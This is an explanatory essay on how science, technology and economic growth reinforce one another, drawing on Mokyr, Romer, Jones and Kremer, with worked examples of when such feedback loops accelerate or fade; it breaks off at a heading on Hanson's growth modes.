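# Self-reinforcing growth of science, technology and the economy, and human control over it

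## How science, technology and growth feed one another

Science, technology and economic growth strengthen one another. Researchers find out how nature works, and engineers use what they find to make better machines, materials and medicines. These let an economy produce more, and a richer economy can pay for more research. This loop is a leading explanation of why people in industrial countries grew steadily richer from about 1800, after many centuries in which incomes barely rose. Some writers also hold that the loop speeds up, that it behaves somewhat like an agent with its own aims, and that people are losing control of it or never had any.

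Science here means the systematic study of the natural world and the knowledge it produces. The economic historian Joel Mokyr defines technology as "the manipulation of nature for human material gain", which includes crop rotation and rules about washing hands as well as turbines. Economic growth is a rise in the output of goods and services, which statisticians usually measure as gross domestic product (GDP) per person, corrected for inflation.

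In positive feedback, a result strengthens its own cause. The growth rate need not rise. In a savings account at 2 per cent, interest enlarges the balance and the larger balance earns more interest, yet the balance keeps growing at 2 per cent a year. If the bank lowered the rate a little each year, the feedback would still be positive, but growth would slow. Showing that science, technology and output reinforce one another therefore does not by itself show that they do so ever faster.

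### From science to technology

Knowledge of nature can help inventors in several ways. Sometimes a law predicts which design will work, as Hooke's law did for eighteenth-century spring makers. A rougher theory may still reduce the number of designs worth trying. Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, adds that inventors also benefit less directly, by borrowing scientific methods such as exact measurement and by using physicists' unresolved disputes as starting points for experiments.

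The steam engine is the usual example of science leading to new technology. Mokyr, who won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on the links between science, technology and growth, traced the engine's origins in his prize lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025). Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke built the first vacuum pump, and Denis Papin built a model engine. Thomas Newcomen's working engine of 1712 cooled steam inside a cylinder until it condensed and left a partial vacuum, and the air outside pushed the piston down. Nobody had reason to expect air to do this before people knew that it has weight and that a vacuum can exist. In an earlier paper, *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), Mokyr finds it hard to see Newcomen succeeding without those natural philosophers. His view is plausible, but nobody can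 measure what would have happened without them.

The main evidence for recent decades comes from patents, because applicants and examiners list earlier work relevant to the invention, including scientific papers. These citations show that companies draw mostly on science done by others. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025), a study of research by companies, counts 6.6 million citations from corporate patents to science. Only 2 per cent go to papers by the firm that owns the patent, 18 per cent go to outside research that followed on from the firm's own, and the rest go to outside research with no tie to the firm.

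Most patents, however, cite no science. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) reports that a small number of patents cite many sources, and that scientific references are more common in young fields. Reliance on science also varies widely between industries. *Open Science, Open Innovation?* (2025) measures it with an index on which 1 is average reliance on scientific literature. The most dependent patent classes, including genetic engineering, score between 4 and 15, while inventors of ergonomic designs or slightly better materials hardly need new science.

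Citations are also ambiguous, because an applicant may cite a paper to acknowledge a debt, meet a legal duty of disclosure, or fill in the background. *Discoverability matters* (2026) points out that a citation count does not measure how deeply the inventor used the work. The same paper reports earlier findings that patents in science-intensive fields draw heavily on publicly funded research. These findings show that public money paid for knowledge that firms later used. They do not measure the return on that money, which depends on which inventions would have appeared without the grants.

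### From technology back to science

Scientists rely on equipment made by engineers and craftsmen. Early microscopes blurred the image and fringed it with false colours. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister built an objective lens that largely corrected both faults. Biologists could then see bacteria clearly, and the germ theory of disease followed. X-ray crystallography, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal from how it scatters X-rays, has by Mokyr's count led to more than twenty Nobel prizes. Rosalind Franklin used it in the work that uncovered the structure of DNA.

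Machines also give scientists something to explain. Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, in an 1824 essay that he wrote after watching a steam engine. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and fifteen years later Ludwig Prandtl published a theory that let engineers calculate a wing's lift and drag. Both theories then helped engineers improve the machines.

Computers and artificial intelligence are also scientific instruments. Mokyr's examples include GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. A program that does part of the reasoning may change the feedback loop more than any lens did.

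Researchers have measured technology's contribution to science much less than science's contribution to technology. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026) notes that scientific papers rarely cite patents and that few studies have looked at the ones that do. Patent citations understate technology's contribution, because most of it reaches the laboratory as purchased equipment, and a biologist who buys a microscope does not cite its patent. Lists of Nobel prizes overstate it, because they leave out the instruments that led to little.

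### From technology to output

A new technique raises output when it lets producers get more from the same labour and materials or sell something nobody could buy before. But somebody has to adopt it, and adoption depends on prices. The economic historian Robert Allen based his account of the Industrial Revolution on this point, and Nuvolari (2026), in *Innovation as economic history*, discusses it alongside Mokyr's. In Allen's account, wages in eighteenth-century Britain were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour and burned fuel paid for itself there well before it would have on much of the Continent. Mokyr rejects the part about wages because British industry often began in low-wage counties with plenty of skilled mechanics, but neither historian doubts that an invention can go unused if people have no reason to adopt it.

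*From stagnation to sustained growth* (Nobel Prize, 2025), the Swedish academy's popular account of the 2025 prize, uses two curves to show how growth has changed. From the early fourteenth century to the early eighteenth, income per person in England and Sweden showed almost no lasting growth, although those centuries brought the printing press and Newton's laws. Over the past 200 years it has grown by about 1.5 per cent a year, a rate at which income doubles every 47 years and rises almost twentyfold in two centuries. At 0.2 per cent, the figure Mokyr (2005) uses for contrast in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, income would rise by only about half in two centuries. The faster growth coincided with a steady flow of inventions, but also with changes in trade, law and government, so the curves alone cannot show how much each contributed.

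Economists usually try to measure technology's contribution to growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting what the growth of labour, machinery and other inputs can explain. They call the remainder growth in total factor productivity. It includes much besides technology, and it can diverge from other signs of invention. Between 1997 and 2015 the number of patents granted in the United States rose by over 5 per cent a year, more than five times as fast as total factor productivity, though many of those patents may have been worth little. Mokyr thinks both measures are flawed and believes that the productivity figures leave out much of what inventions do for people. His examples in *The Next Age of Invention* (2014) are aspirin, light bulbs and chlorinated water, which changed lives but cost so little that they hardly show in the national accounts.

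He may well be right about welfare, but a benefit that never becomes income cannot be taxed or saved, so it does not fund the next round of research.

### From output to research

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the other half of the 2025 prize, modelled this link in 1992. Households save part of their income, and firms spend the savings on research and development because a patent on a better product gives them a monopoly until a rival invents a better one. Governments also fund research through taxes. If research spending stays a constant share of output, it grows as fast as output.

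The share of income spent on research need not stay constant. In the model, firms may spend too little on research because later inventors can build on an idea without paying its author. They may also spend too much, because a firm counts profits taken from a rival as a gain, while society as a whole does not benefit from the transfer. Politics also affects the share. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the American government greatly expanded research and technical education in response to the changed rivalry rather than a change in national income.

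In a letter that Nuvolari quotes, James Watt credited the success of his partnership with Matthew Boulton partly to "the opulence of this country", along with the science of the previous age and the enterprise of his own age. He thought that in another country they might have stayed "mere theorists".

Growth can also pay for education, but education does not always lead to invention. Scandinavians were unusually literate in the late eighteenth century but industrialised after the British. Mokyr argues that the average level of education matters less than "upper-tail human capital", the skills of a small number of very able scientists, engineers and craftsmen. Koschnick found some support for this in English books of 1740–1779. Technical works by fellows of the Royal Society, the country's leading scientific body, drew on scientific knowledge about 9 per cent more than other technical works,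 and those by members of the Society of Arts, which promoted useful inventions, about 13 per cent more. Works by engineers as a group showed no such difference. These figures suggest who brought scientific knowledge into technology, but not whether rising output had produced such people. Of the four links, this one has the least historical evidence.

### Mokyr's account of useful knowledge

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is knowledge about nature, which includes laws as well as tables of tides, catalogues of plants and the melting points of metals. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for making or doing something. The division resembles the one between science and technology, but propositional knowledge also covers many simple facts that people would not usually call science.

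Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, which Mokyr calls its epistemic base. James Lind recommended citrus fruit against scurvy without knowing that the disease comes from a lack of vitamin C. The epistemic base was very narrow, because people knew only that the cure worked. A ship's surgeon with only that knowledge could not tell whether boiled juice would work as well, or what to try where no lemons grew. Mokyr (2002), in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?*, argues that when the base is narrow, people find it hard to improve a technique, adapt it or put it to new uses. They soon meet diminishing returns, with each further advance needing more effort than the last. A wider base delays those diminishing returns. If the base itself widens, partly because people learn from using the technique, propositional knowledge and technique can keep each other growing.

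In Mokyr's account, ship-building, firearms, pumps and textile machinery each had breakthroughs before about 1750, but each then reached a plateau. He therefore found the Industrial Revolution's burst of inventions between 1760 and 1800 less striking than the way improvement gathered force after 1820, with high-pressure steam engines, the hot blast for smelting iron (1829) and the telegraph.

Besides ignorance, Mokyr describes two other brakes on early growth, population and plunder. When incomes rose, more children survived, more people worked the same land, and income per head fell back. Most early growth came from trade and better markets, and rich towns attracted armies and tax collectors. Spanish soldiers and heavy royal taxes ruined the southern Netherlands, one of the most prosperous places in Europe in the early sixteenth century. China's wealth attracted repeated invasions, which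 undid much of what it had gained. Even in peace, growth from trade slows once merchants have made the profitable exchanges. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, calls these early periods of growth "efflorescences" and says that none lasted more than a few generations. "Stagnation" is a little too strong a word for this history, since by estimates that Mokyr accepts, English and Dutch output roughly doubled between the late Middle Ages and 1700. Spread over some three centuries, however, that is only about a quarter of a per cent a year.

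Mokyr argues that the earlier limits on growth gave way together because of what he calls the Industrial Enlightenment. In eighteenth-century Europe, the belief spread that systematic inquiry could improve production, as did societies, lectures and encyclopaedias that made knowledge easier to get. Britain also had many craftsmen who could build what others designed, and a government that sided with inventors against machine-breakers. Once output grew every year, it outpaced population growth, and knowledge that thousands of people held in print was much harder to plunder than a town's wealth.

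For a long time the case rested on examples. Koschnick made the first quantitative test, using about 286,000 titles printed between 1600 and 1800 and short descriptions of patents. Titles in that period filled a whole front page and served as abstracts. He used a language model trained on historical English to measure how similar any two titles are in meaning. A title counts as innovative if it resembles the next twenty years of its field more than the field's past. It counts as having received a spillover if it resembles recent work of the other kind (propositional for a technical title, prescriptive for a scientific one) more closely than earlier titles in its own field did.

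Koschnick then tests whether titles with larger spillovers were more innovative than others in the same field and year. He reports the result as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity associated with a one per cent change in another, other things held fixed. He calls the feedback positive when the elasticity is above zero in both directions.

| Period | Propositional to prescriptive | Prescriptive to propositional |
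| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1720 | negative | neutral |
| 1720–1739 | turning | neutral |
| 1740–1759 | positive | positive |
| 1760–1779 | positive (0.146) | positive (0.114) |

An elasticity of 0.146 means that a doubling of the spillover went with 10.6 per cent more innovation, because 2 to the power 0.146 is about 1.106. An elasticity of 0.114 means roughly 8 per cent more. The early negative values also make sense, because a bad theory can be worse for an engineer than no theory. For example, Aristotle's followers held that nature abhors a vacuum, which implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height, but real pumps failed above ten metres.

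Koschnick also ran the same calculation with spillovers from 44 other subject classes, such as poetry, law and medicine. For 1760–1779 none matched the real pair, so a drift in the language is an unlikely explanation. He stresses that the results are associations and not proof that spillovers caused innovation. The positive value for technical works in 1760–1779 loses statistical significance if the measure of spillovers includes patents. On the whole, the test is good evidence that the two kinds of knowledge began to reinforce each other about when Mokyr said they did. However, it covers one country and only the knowledge half of the loop, and it does not show whether growth accelerated, since a positive elasticity is compatible with steady or even fading growth.

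### The objection that science came late

Many historians have denied that science did much for the Industrial Revolution. The physics of the steam engine was worked out only in the mid-nineteenth century, almost 150 years after Newcomen built his engine. The historian Donald Cardwell remarked that the textile machines central to the Industrial Revolution contained nothing that "would have puzzled Archimedes". Several of the great inventors, including George Stephenson, had little or no formal training. If technology could advance this far without science, perhaps science began to contribute to technology only later, in which case the loop cannot explain how modern growth began.

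Mokyr concedes most of the objectors' facts, including that many important early inventions owed little directly to science. He replies that they define knowledge too narrowly and ask how the wave of invention began instead of what kept it going. Eighteenth-century investigators measured and tabulated heat, friction and the strength of materials long before anyone could explain them, and engineers could use the tables without the explanation. John Smeaton tested model waterwheels by changing one thing at a time, without an adequate theory of moving water. Traditional wheels captured 30 to 40 per cent of the water's energy; his improved type and others of the period reached 60 to 80 per cent. Tinkering can start a wave of invention, but Mokyr thinks that with tinkering alone this one would have run into diminishing returns and "fizzled out", as earlier waves had.

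The reply is persuasive about waterwheels and chemistry but less so about cotton. Koschnick found no significant effect of scientific spillovers on textile patents, as the objectors would predict. The claim that progress would otherwise have fizzled out is counterfactual. Earlier plateaus support it, but those societies differed from industrial Britain in many other ways. Mokyr himself allows that science and technology may both have sprung from some third set of causes, in which case part of their joint rise would not be due to mutual reinforcement. *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025), on the blog Conversable Economist, welcomed the prize but described growth through innovation as "not yet fully explained", which seems fair. The objection has little force for the twentieth century, with its industrial laboratories and X-ray crystallography, and whether the loop exists today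 does not depend on which side is right about 1760.

### From the loop to a loss of control

The argument that leads from this loop to the loss of human control has five premises.

1. The loop exists: science, technology and output strengthen one another.
2. The loop accelerates.
3. The loop has a direction of its own, whatever people want from it.
4. People cannot redirect it.
5. So human control over the long run is lost, or people never held it.

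Each premise needs its own evidence. A loop can exist and run at a constant rate, like the savings account. It can accelerate in whatever direction buyers and voters choose. It can also have a direction of its own that a determined government can still change. The last step begins with "so", but the four before it are not enough to establish it. Control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and people who cannot redirect the loop now might learn to do so later. People can also lack control without a loop. A peasant in 1300, for example, lived in an economy that hardly grew and had very little say over the long run.

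Writers accept different parts of the list. The economist Robert Gordon disputes acceleration because he thinks inventors have already made most of the discoveries that could transform daily life. Mokyr accepts the loop and sees technological change speeding up. He grants that competition leaves a country little freedom to stop: "If we do not, someone else will", he wrote in *The Next Age of Invention*. But he does not conclude that people have lost control. He expects new inventions to repair much of the damage earlier ones did, and in 2017 he set aside the idea of machines more powerful than people as speculative. In his Nobel lecture, he worries that institutions, which in the past usually adapted to new technology, but slowly, may now have too little time.

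## When a reinforcing loop speeds up and when it fades

Mokyr sees technological change speeding up, but positive feedback alone does not guarantee that, as with the savings account. Each round of research helps the next, but it also brings diminishing returns closer. Growth speeds up only if the help outweighs the added difficulty.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, illustrate the condition with a system that reinvests a tenth of its output. At first, 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and 2 of those are reinvested, so inputs grow by 1 per cent. Once inputs have reached 400, growing by 1 per cent takes 4 new units, so output must have doubled to 40. If output has reached only 35, growth slows to just under 0.9 per cent, and if it has reached 50, growth rises to 1.25 per cent, though the feedback is positive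 in all three cases.

### How research adds to the stock of ideas

Most economic models of the loop start from the idea that ideas are nonrival, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Paul Romer put this property at the centre of his theory of growth, for which he shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives the example of a firm whose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. To make twice as many drives, the firm needs a second factory and workforce, but it can use the same design again. If 20,000 hours would have produced a 30-megabyte drive, a firm that doubled everything, including the engineers' hours, would have tripled its output of storage. An economy's income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the stock per head.

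Romer also assumed that the growth rate of this stock is proportional to the skilled labour employed in research. Under this assumption, a research workforce of constant size that raises the stock by 2 per cent this year will still raise it by 2 per cent a century from now, when that is a much larger absolute addition. If research labour doubles, the growth rate doubles permanently.

Charles Jones, now at Stanford, found this hard to square with the facts, because industrial countries had been adding researchers for decades and their growth had not sped up. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified version of Romer's model. In the notation that Jones uses in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), its central equation is:

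new ideas per year = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the stock of ideas, measured by the productivity it makes possible, and R is research labour. The two exponents carry the economics.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the output of new ideas changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year. Usually some researchers duplicate each other's work, which makes λ smaller. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers yields only 41 per cent more ideas. In the equation, λ stays the same whether there are a thousand researchers or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only as far as people can split research into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

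The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly proportional improvements become harder to find. It combines two opposite effects. Old ideas help researchers find new ones, as calculus helped engineers, but researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first. If β is 0, the same number of researchers always produces the same percentage growth, which is Romer's case. If β is between 0 and 1, they find more each year as knowledge accumulates, but not enough to keep the growth rate from falling. If β is above 1, they find less each year in absolute terms. Some papers write φ (phi) for 1 − β, so Romer's case is φ = 1.

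### Fading, steady and accelerating growth

Whether the loop can speed up on its own, with research labour held fixed, depends on how strongly new ideas respond to existing ones. The elasticity that measures this response is 1 − β in Jones's equation. Other channels can add to it, as population and research budgets do below, and the total elasticity is 1 − β plus these additions.

The growth rate is the number of new ideas per year divided by the stock of ideas. Suppose the stock rises by 1 per cent. If the total elasticity is 0.5, new ideas per year rise by only 0.5 per cent, so the growth rate falls. If the elasticity is 1, both rise by 1 per cent and the growth rate stays the same. If it is 1.5, new ideas per year rise by 1.5 per cent, so the growth rate rises. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this last case self-sustaining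 acceleration, a rising growth rate that needs no growth in inputs from outside the loop.

Each case in the table starts with a technology level of 1 and growth of 2 per cent a year. Each cell gives the technology level, with the growth rate in brackets.

| Year | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 50 | 2.25 (1.33%) | 2.7 (2%) | 4 (4%) |
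| 75 | 3.1 (1.14%) | 4.5 (2%) | 16 (8%) |
| 90 | 3.6 (1.05%) | 6.0 (2%) | 100 (20%) |
| 100 | 4 (1%) | 7.4 (2%) | no finite value |

The left-hand column is (1 + t/100)² and the right-hand column is 1/(1 − t/100)², where t is the number of years. The middle column is ordinary compound growth.

After a century at elasticity 0.5, the researchers produce twice as much new technology per year as at the start, but the stock of technology has quadrupled, so its growth rate has halved. Someone living in that economy would see research becoming more productive every year and could easily mistake this for accelerating growth. Doubling times show the difference. At elasticity 0.5, the first doubling takes 41 years and the second takes 59. At elasticity 1, every doubling takes 35 years. At elasticity 1.5, the first three doublings take 29, 21 and 15 years.

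Nobody can count ideas, so the scale economists use to measure A is partly a choice. If they used the square root of A, the left-hand column would rise from 1 to 2 in a straight line, with an elasticity of 0 instead of 0.5. Its growth rate would still halve over the century. Raising A to any positive power changes the elasticity without moving it across the threshold of 1.

### Growth that depends on outside inputs

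An economy can also grow steadily at an elasticity below 1 if something outside the loop keeps adding to research. In Jones's model, steady growth in technology equals λ/β times the growth of research labour. If β is 0.5, as in the left-hand column, λ is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year indefinitely instead of slowing down. A hundred years of steady 2 per cent growth could therefore come from either Romer's economy with a constant number of researchers or Jones's economy with a growing number, and the growth curve alone would not show which.

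Romer's and Jones's models differ in how governments can affect growth. If a subsidy permanently doubles the number of researchers, Romer's economy grows twice as fast from then on. In Jones's economy, growth jumps from 2 to 4 per cent and then drifts back to its long-run rate of 2 per cent, leaving technology at four times the level it would otherwise have reached. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, describes how a research subsidy could even lower long-run growth, by drawing people into research who would otherwise have had more children.

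Robert Solow, whose own theory of the 1950s took technological progress as given, criticised models that need an elasticity of exactly 1. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, Solow (1994) wrote that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect that exact value. His argument was about capital, meaning machines, buildings and skills, but it applies equally to ideas. If output is proportional to capital to the power 1.05, 20 per cent more capital yields slightly more than 21 per cent more output. Statisticians might never detect so small a departure from proportionality. Yet with this exponent, if people save a tenth of their income and capital is worth one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years, or 600 if capital is worth three years' output. With an exponent slightly below 1, growth eventually fades.

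Jones accepts the point but answers that every model of steady exponential growth needs some quantity that grows in exact proportion to its size. Solow's model simply assumes that technology grows this way. Jones instead assumes it of population, because people reproduce in proportion to their number. This is a better reason than anyone has offered for ideas or capital, but the population growth rate can still change, since people can decide to have fewer children.

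### What a divergence means

In the right-hand column of the table, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 100 years, and technology passes every finite level before year 100. Mathematicians call this a divergence or singularity.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of feedback in AI research, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some limit that the equation omits, such as scarce materials or the laws of physics, will slow growth before that happens. Davidson and colleagues write that, in practice, accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve, which steepens and later flattens.

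When a model diverges, its growth never settles at a steady rate, so something outside the equation must stop the acceleration. The date of the divergence is little guide to when that will happen or what level technology will have reached by then. If technology can never exceed 100 times its starting level, for example, the equation must fail by year 90, but it might describe most of the hundredfold rise fairly well before then.

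Growth can also keep accelerating without technology becoming infinite at a finite date. If new ideas per year are proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm, the elasticity is always above 1 but falls towards 1 as A grows. Technology then grows doubly exponentially: its growth rate itself grows exponentially, so it eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential.

Ord's more important objection is that new ideas take time to help researchers. The equations so far assume they help at once, but in reality somebody has to publish the idea, build the instrument and train people to use it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If new technology in the right-hand column reached researchers only once every ten years, they would add ideas throughout each decade at the rate set by the technology they had at its start. By year 100, technology would stand at about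 23 times its starting level instead of infinity. Ten years later it would stand at about 45 times, so growth would still be accelerating.

Ord proves that no amount of improvement per round can produce a divergence if the generation time is fixed or cannot fall below some minimum. The generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. If the first round took ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, all the rounds together would take twenty years. No laboratory or factory is likely to keep shortening its rounds like this for long. This is a good reason to disbelieve a predicted date for a divergence, but it doesn't rule out a long period of accelerating growth.

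### Combining several channels

New technology can help researchers both directly and through its effect on output. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the total elasticity by multiplying the elasticities along each path and then adding the products.

Suppose that 1 per cent better technology raises output by 0.8 per cent, that research budgets rise in proportion to output, and that 1 per cent more research spending yields 0.5 per cent more ideas. Through higher output and larger budgets, the improvement then produces 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4 per cent more ideas. The elasticities multiply because each step scales the percentage change it receives. If the same improvement also helps researchers directly, yielding 0.5 per cent more ideas at unchanged budgets, the total is 0.9 per cent. Growth would still fade, but a slightly stronger response at any step could push the total above 1 per cent, and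 growth would then speed up.

Because the links in a path are multiplied together, one weak link can disable the whole path. If governments and firms choose to spend none of the extra output on research, the path through output contributes nothing, however much technology raises output. The contributions of all the paths are added together, so acceleration does not require any single path to reach 1.

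These elasticities can change. A bottleneck, which is a scarce input that limits output however abundant the other inputs become, lowers the elasticity as growth proceeds. If a product goes through two stages of work that each take an hour, speeding up one stage by 1 per cent at first speeds up the whole process by about 0.5 per cent. Once that stage is ten times as fast as the other, a further 1 per cent gains only about 0.09 per cent. Even if the stage took no time at all, the process would still take one hour, half the original time. Cunningham and colleagues show that a loop that improves only one such stage may accelerate for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. A total elasticity above 1 today may therefore not stay above 1 over the next decade.

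### Closing the loop through population

So far, we have assumed that research labour is fixed or grows for reasons outside the model. For most of history, however, population depended on how much food people could produce, so better technology could indirectly increase the number of researchers. William Petty remarked in 1682 that an ingenious person is more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400.

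Jones illustrates the loop with an imaginary early society that takes 1,000 years to find a new idea. Population then grows until income per head falls back to subsistence, which is the brake Mokyr described. But the larger population finds its next idea sooner, perhaps in 800 years. Each round is shorter than the last, though living standards hardly change.

The elasticity rule shows how strong this path has to be. If 1 per cent more people on the same land lowers output per person by 0.5 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement in technology can support 2 per cent more people before income per head returns to subsistence. If λ is 0.5, 2 per cent more researchers find about 1 per cent more ideas, so the population path has an elasticity of 1. Adding the direct elasticity of 0.5 gives a total of 1.5. The loop, which faded when the number of researchers was fixed, now accelerates as fast as the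 one in the right-hand column of the table.

In general, suppose output per person falls by b per cent when population rises by 1 per cent. The total elasticity is then 1 − β + λ/b, and growth accelerates if λ/b is greater than β. Scarcer land makes b larger, which weakens the path through population.

This calculation assumes that population adjusts to technology immediately. In Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which Jones sets out in *Growth and Ideas*, population rises gradually whenever income exceeds subsistence. Lee also assumed that the growth rate of ideas rises only in proportion to the logarithm of population. Output per person then grows doubly exponentially, so it accelerates without becoming infinite in finite time. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, population and productivity do become infinite in finite time. Both models have the same loop from people to ideas and back to people, but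 their results differ because the two economists chose different mathematical forms for the links.

The population path can also stop working. Once incomes rose far enough, people in one country after another began to have fewer children, which is called the demographic transition. Better technology then no longer leads to more people, and the elasticity of this path drops to zero or below. In the example, the total falls from 1.5 back to 0.5. Growth can then stay steady only while population, or the share of people doing research, keeps rising for some other reason. If both stop rising, new ideas still appear every year, but growth fades as in the left-hand column.

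Better education could in principle substitute for adding researchers, since it makes each one more skilled, but Jones thinks that this works only for a time. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, twenty years of it more than double her productivity. But if the next generation also gets twenty years, it is no more productive than the last. For growth to continue, the amount each generation learns per hour of schooling would have to rise in proportion to what its parents knew, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that this happens.

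### Closing the loop through research budgets

Output can also return to research as funding. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which research spending is a fixed share of output. Better technology then leads to more new ideas both directly and by raising output, which increases research spending. For example, if a 1 per cent improvement in technology directly yields 0.5 per cent more ideas and raises output by 1 per cent, and 1 per cent more spending yields 0.4 per cent more ideas, the total elasticity is 0.9. Because this is below 1, growth fades when the population is constant, though more slowly than it would with fixed research budgets.

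Some of the extra output also goes into machines and buildings, which raise output further. If 1 per cent more capital raises output by a third of 1 per cent, then 1 per cent better technology raises output by 1.5 per cent, instead of 1 per cent, once capital has adjusted. The path through budgets then contributes 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the total becomes 1.1. Ordinary investment has turned a fading loop into an accelerating one, although neither the difficulty of research nor the share of output spent on it has changed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive the general condition for economies in which several such stocks grow together. Growth accelerates if the technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

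When the feedback is too weak for that, Le Van and colleagues find the same dependence on population as Jones does. Spending a larger share of output on research raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. They also show that innovation can swing between high and low periods, rather than speeding up or fading, if each discovery makes the next one very much harder and old knowledge gradually becomes obsolete. However, they chose the numbers for that result as a theoretical stress test, not to match any real economy.

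A growing budget adds less research than these figures suggest if most of the money pays for people. Suppose research receives 2 per cent of output every year and wages rise as fast as output per person. The budget then pays for the same fraction of the workforce however rich the country becomes, so the number of researchers again depends on population. Only the money spent on instruments, materials and computers can add to research without adding people. Machines that did the researchers' work would remove this restriction, which is why economists have recently returned to these equations.

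If research effort rose by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent improvement in technology, the total elasticity would be 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when λ/β is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. When growth is steady, economists can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if technology improves by 2 per cent a year while research effort grows by 4 per cent, the return is 0.5. At that return, the loop would fade even if every gain in technology produced an equal percentage gain in research effort.

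## What the record of economic growth shows

Direct measures of technology go back only a century or two, so the tests of whether self-reinforcing growth has sped up that cover the longest periods use population as a proxy. Population followed technology fairly closely when most people lived near subsistence.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past world population. The growth rate had risen with population, and their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, explains that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. The result was still puzzling, because a formula that described two thousand years of history well led to an impossible future.

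### Kremer's test

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, added an economic explanation for von Foerster's curve and extended the data back to one million BC. He assumed that population settles at the level technology can feed, and that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population. Doubling the population then doubles the growth rate of technology, and with it the growth rate of population. In the terms of the previous section, the elasticity is 2, because the number of people added each year rises with the square of population. If technology had improved at a rate that did not depend on the number of inventors, the growth rate of population would be unrelated to its size.

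Kremer compared the population growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at the start of the period. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. The fitted line passes close to zero growth at zero population, as his theory requires, and accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. Much of that fit comes from the last two centuries, when both population and growth were high. When he gave long periods more weight, because random shocks average out over them, the figure fell to 62 per cent, but the slope barely changed. Averages over very long periods also suggest that growth began to accelerate before the Industrial Revolution.

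| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000–10,000 BC | under 0.00073% | over 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1–1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 34 years |

Random errors in the ancient figures work against Kremer's prediction that larger populations grow faster. If scholars underestimate the population of some century, growth into the next century looks too fast, so a small population seems to go with rapid growth. A shared bias could favor his prediction if the scholars already believed in smooth acceleration and filled the gaps to match. But Kremer thinks that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas is his main source, believed growth came in bursts followed by plateaus.

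His other test depends less on those estimates. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and nearly ended contact between them. If more people means more inventions, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
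| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World led, the Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. If land area made no difference, the chance of four regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24. Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of tiny Flinders Island nearby died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

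Four or five cases cannot rule out other explanations, such as the Old World having more plants and animals worth domesticating. When Kremer set his equation to reproduce the Old World's density, it gave the Americas about a sixth of the density they actually had. The comparison is good evidence that larger connected populations invent more and forget less, but much weaker evidence that growth rises in exact proportion to population.

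### Hanson's growth modes

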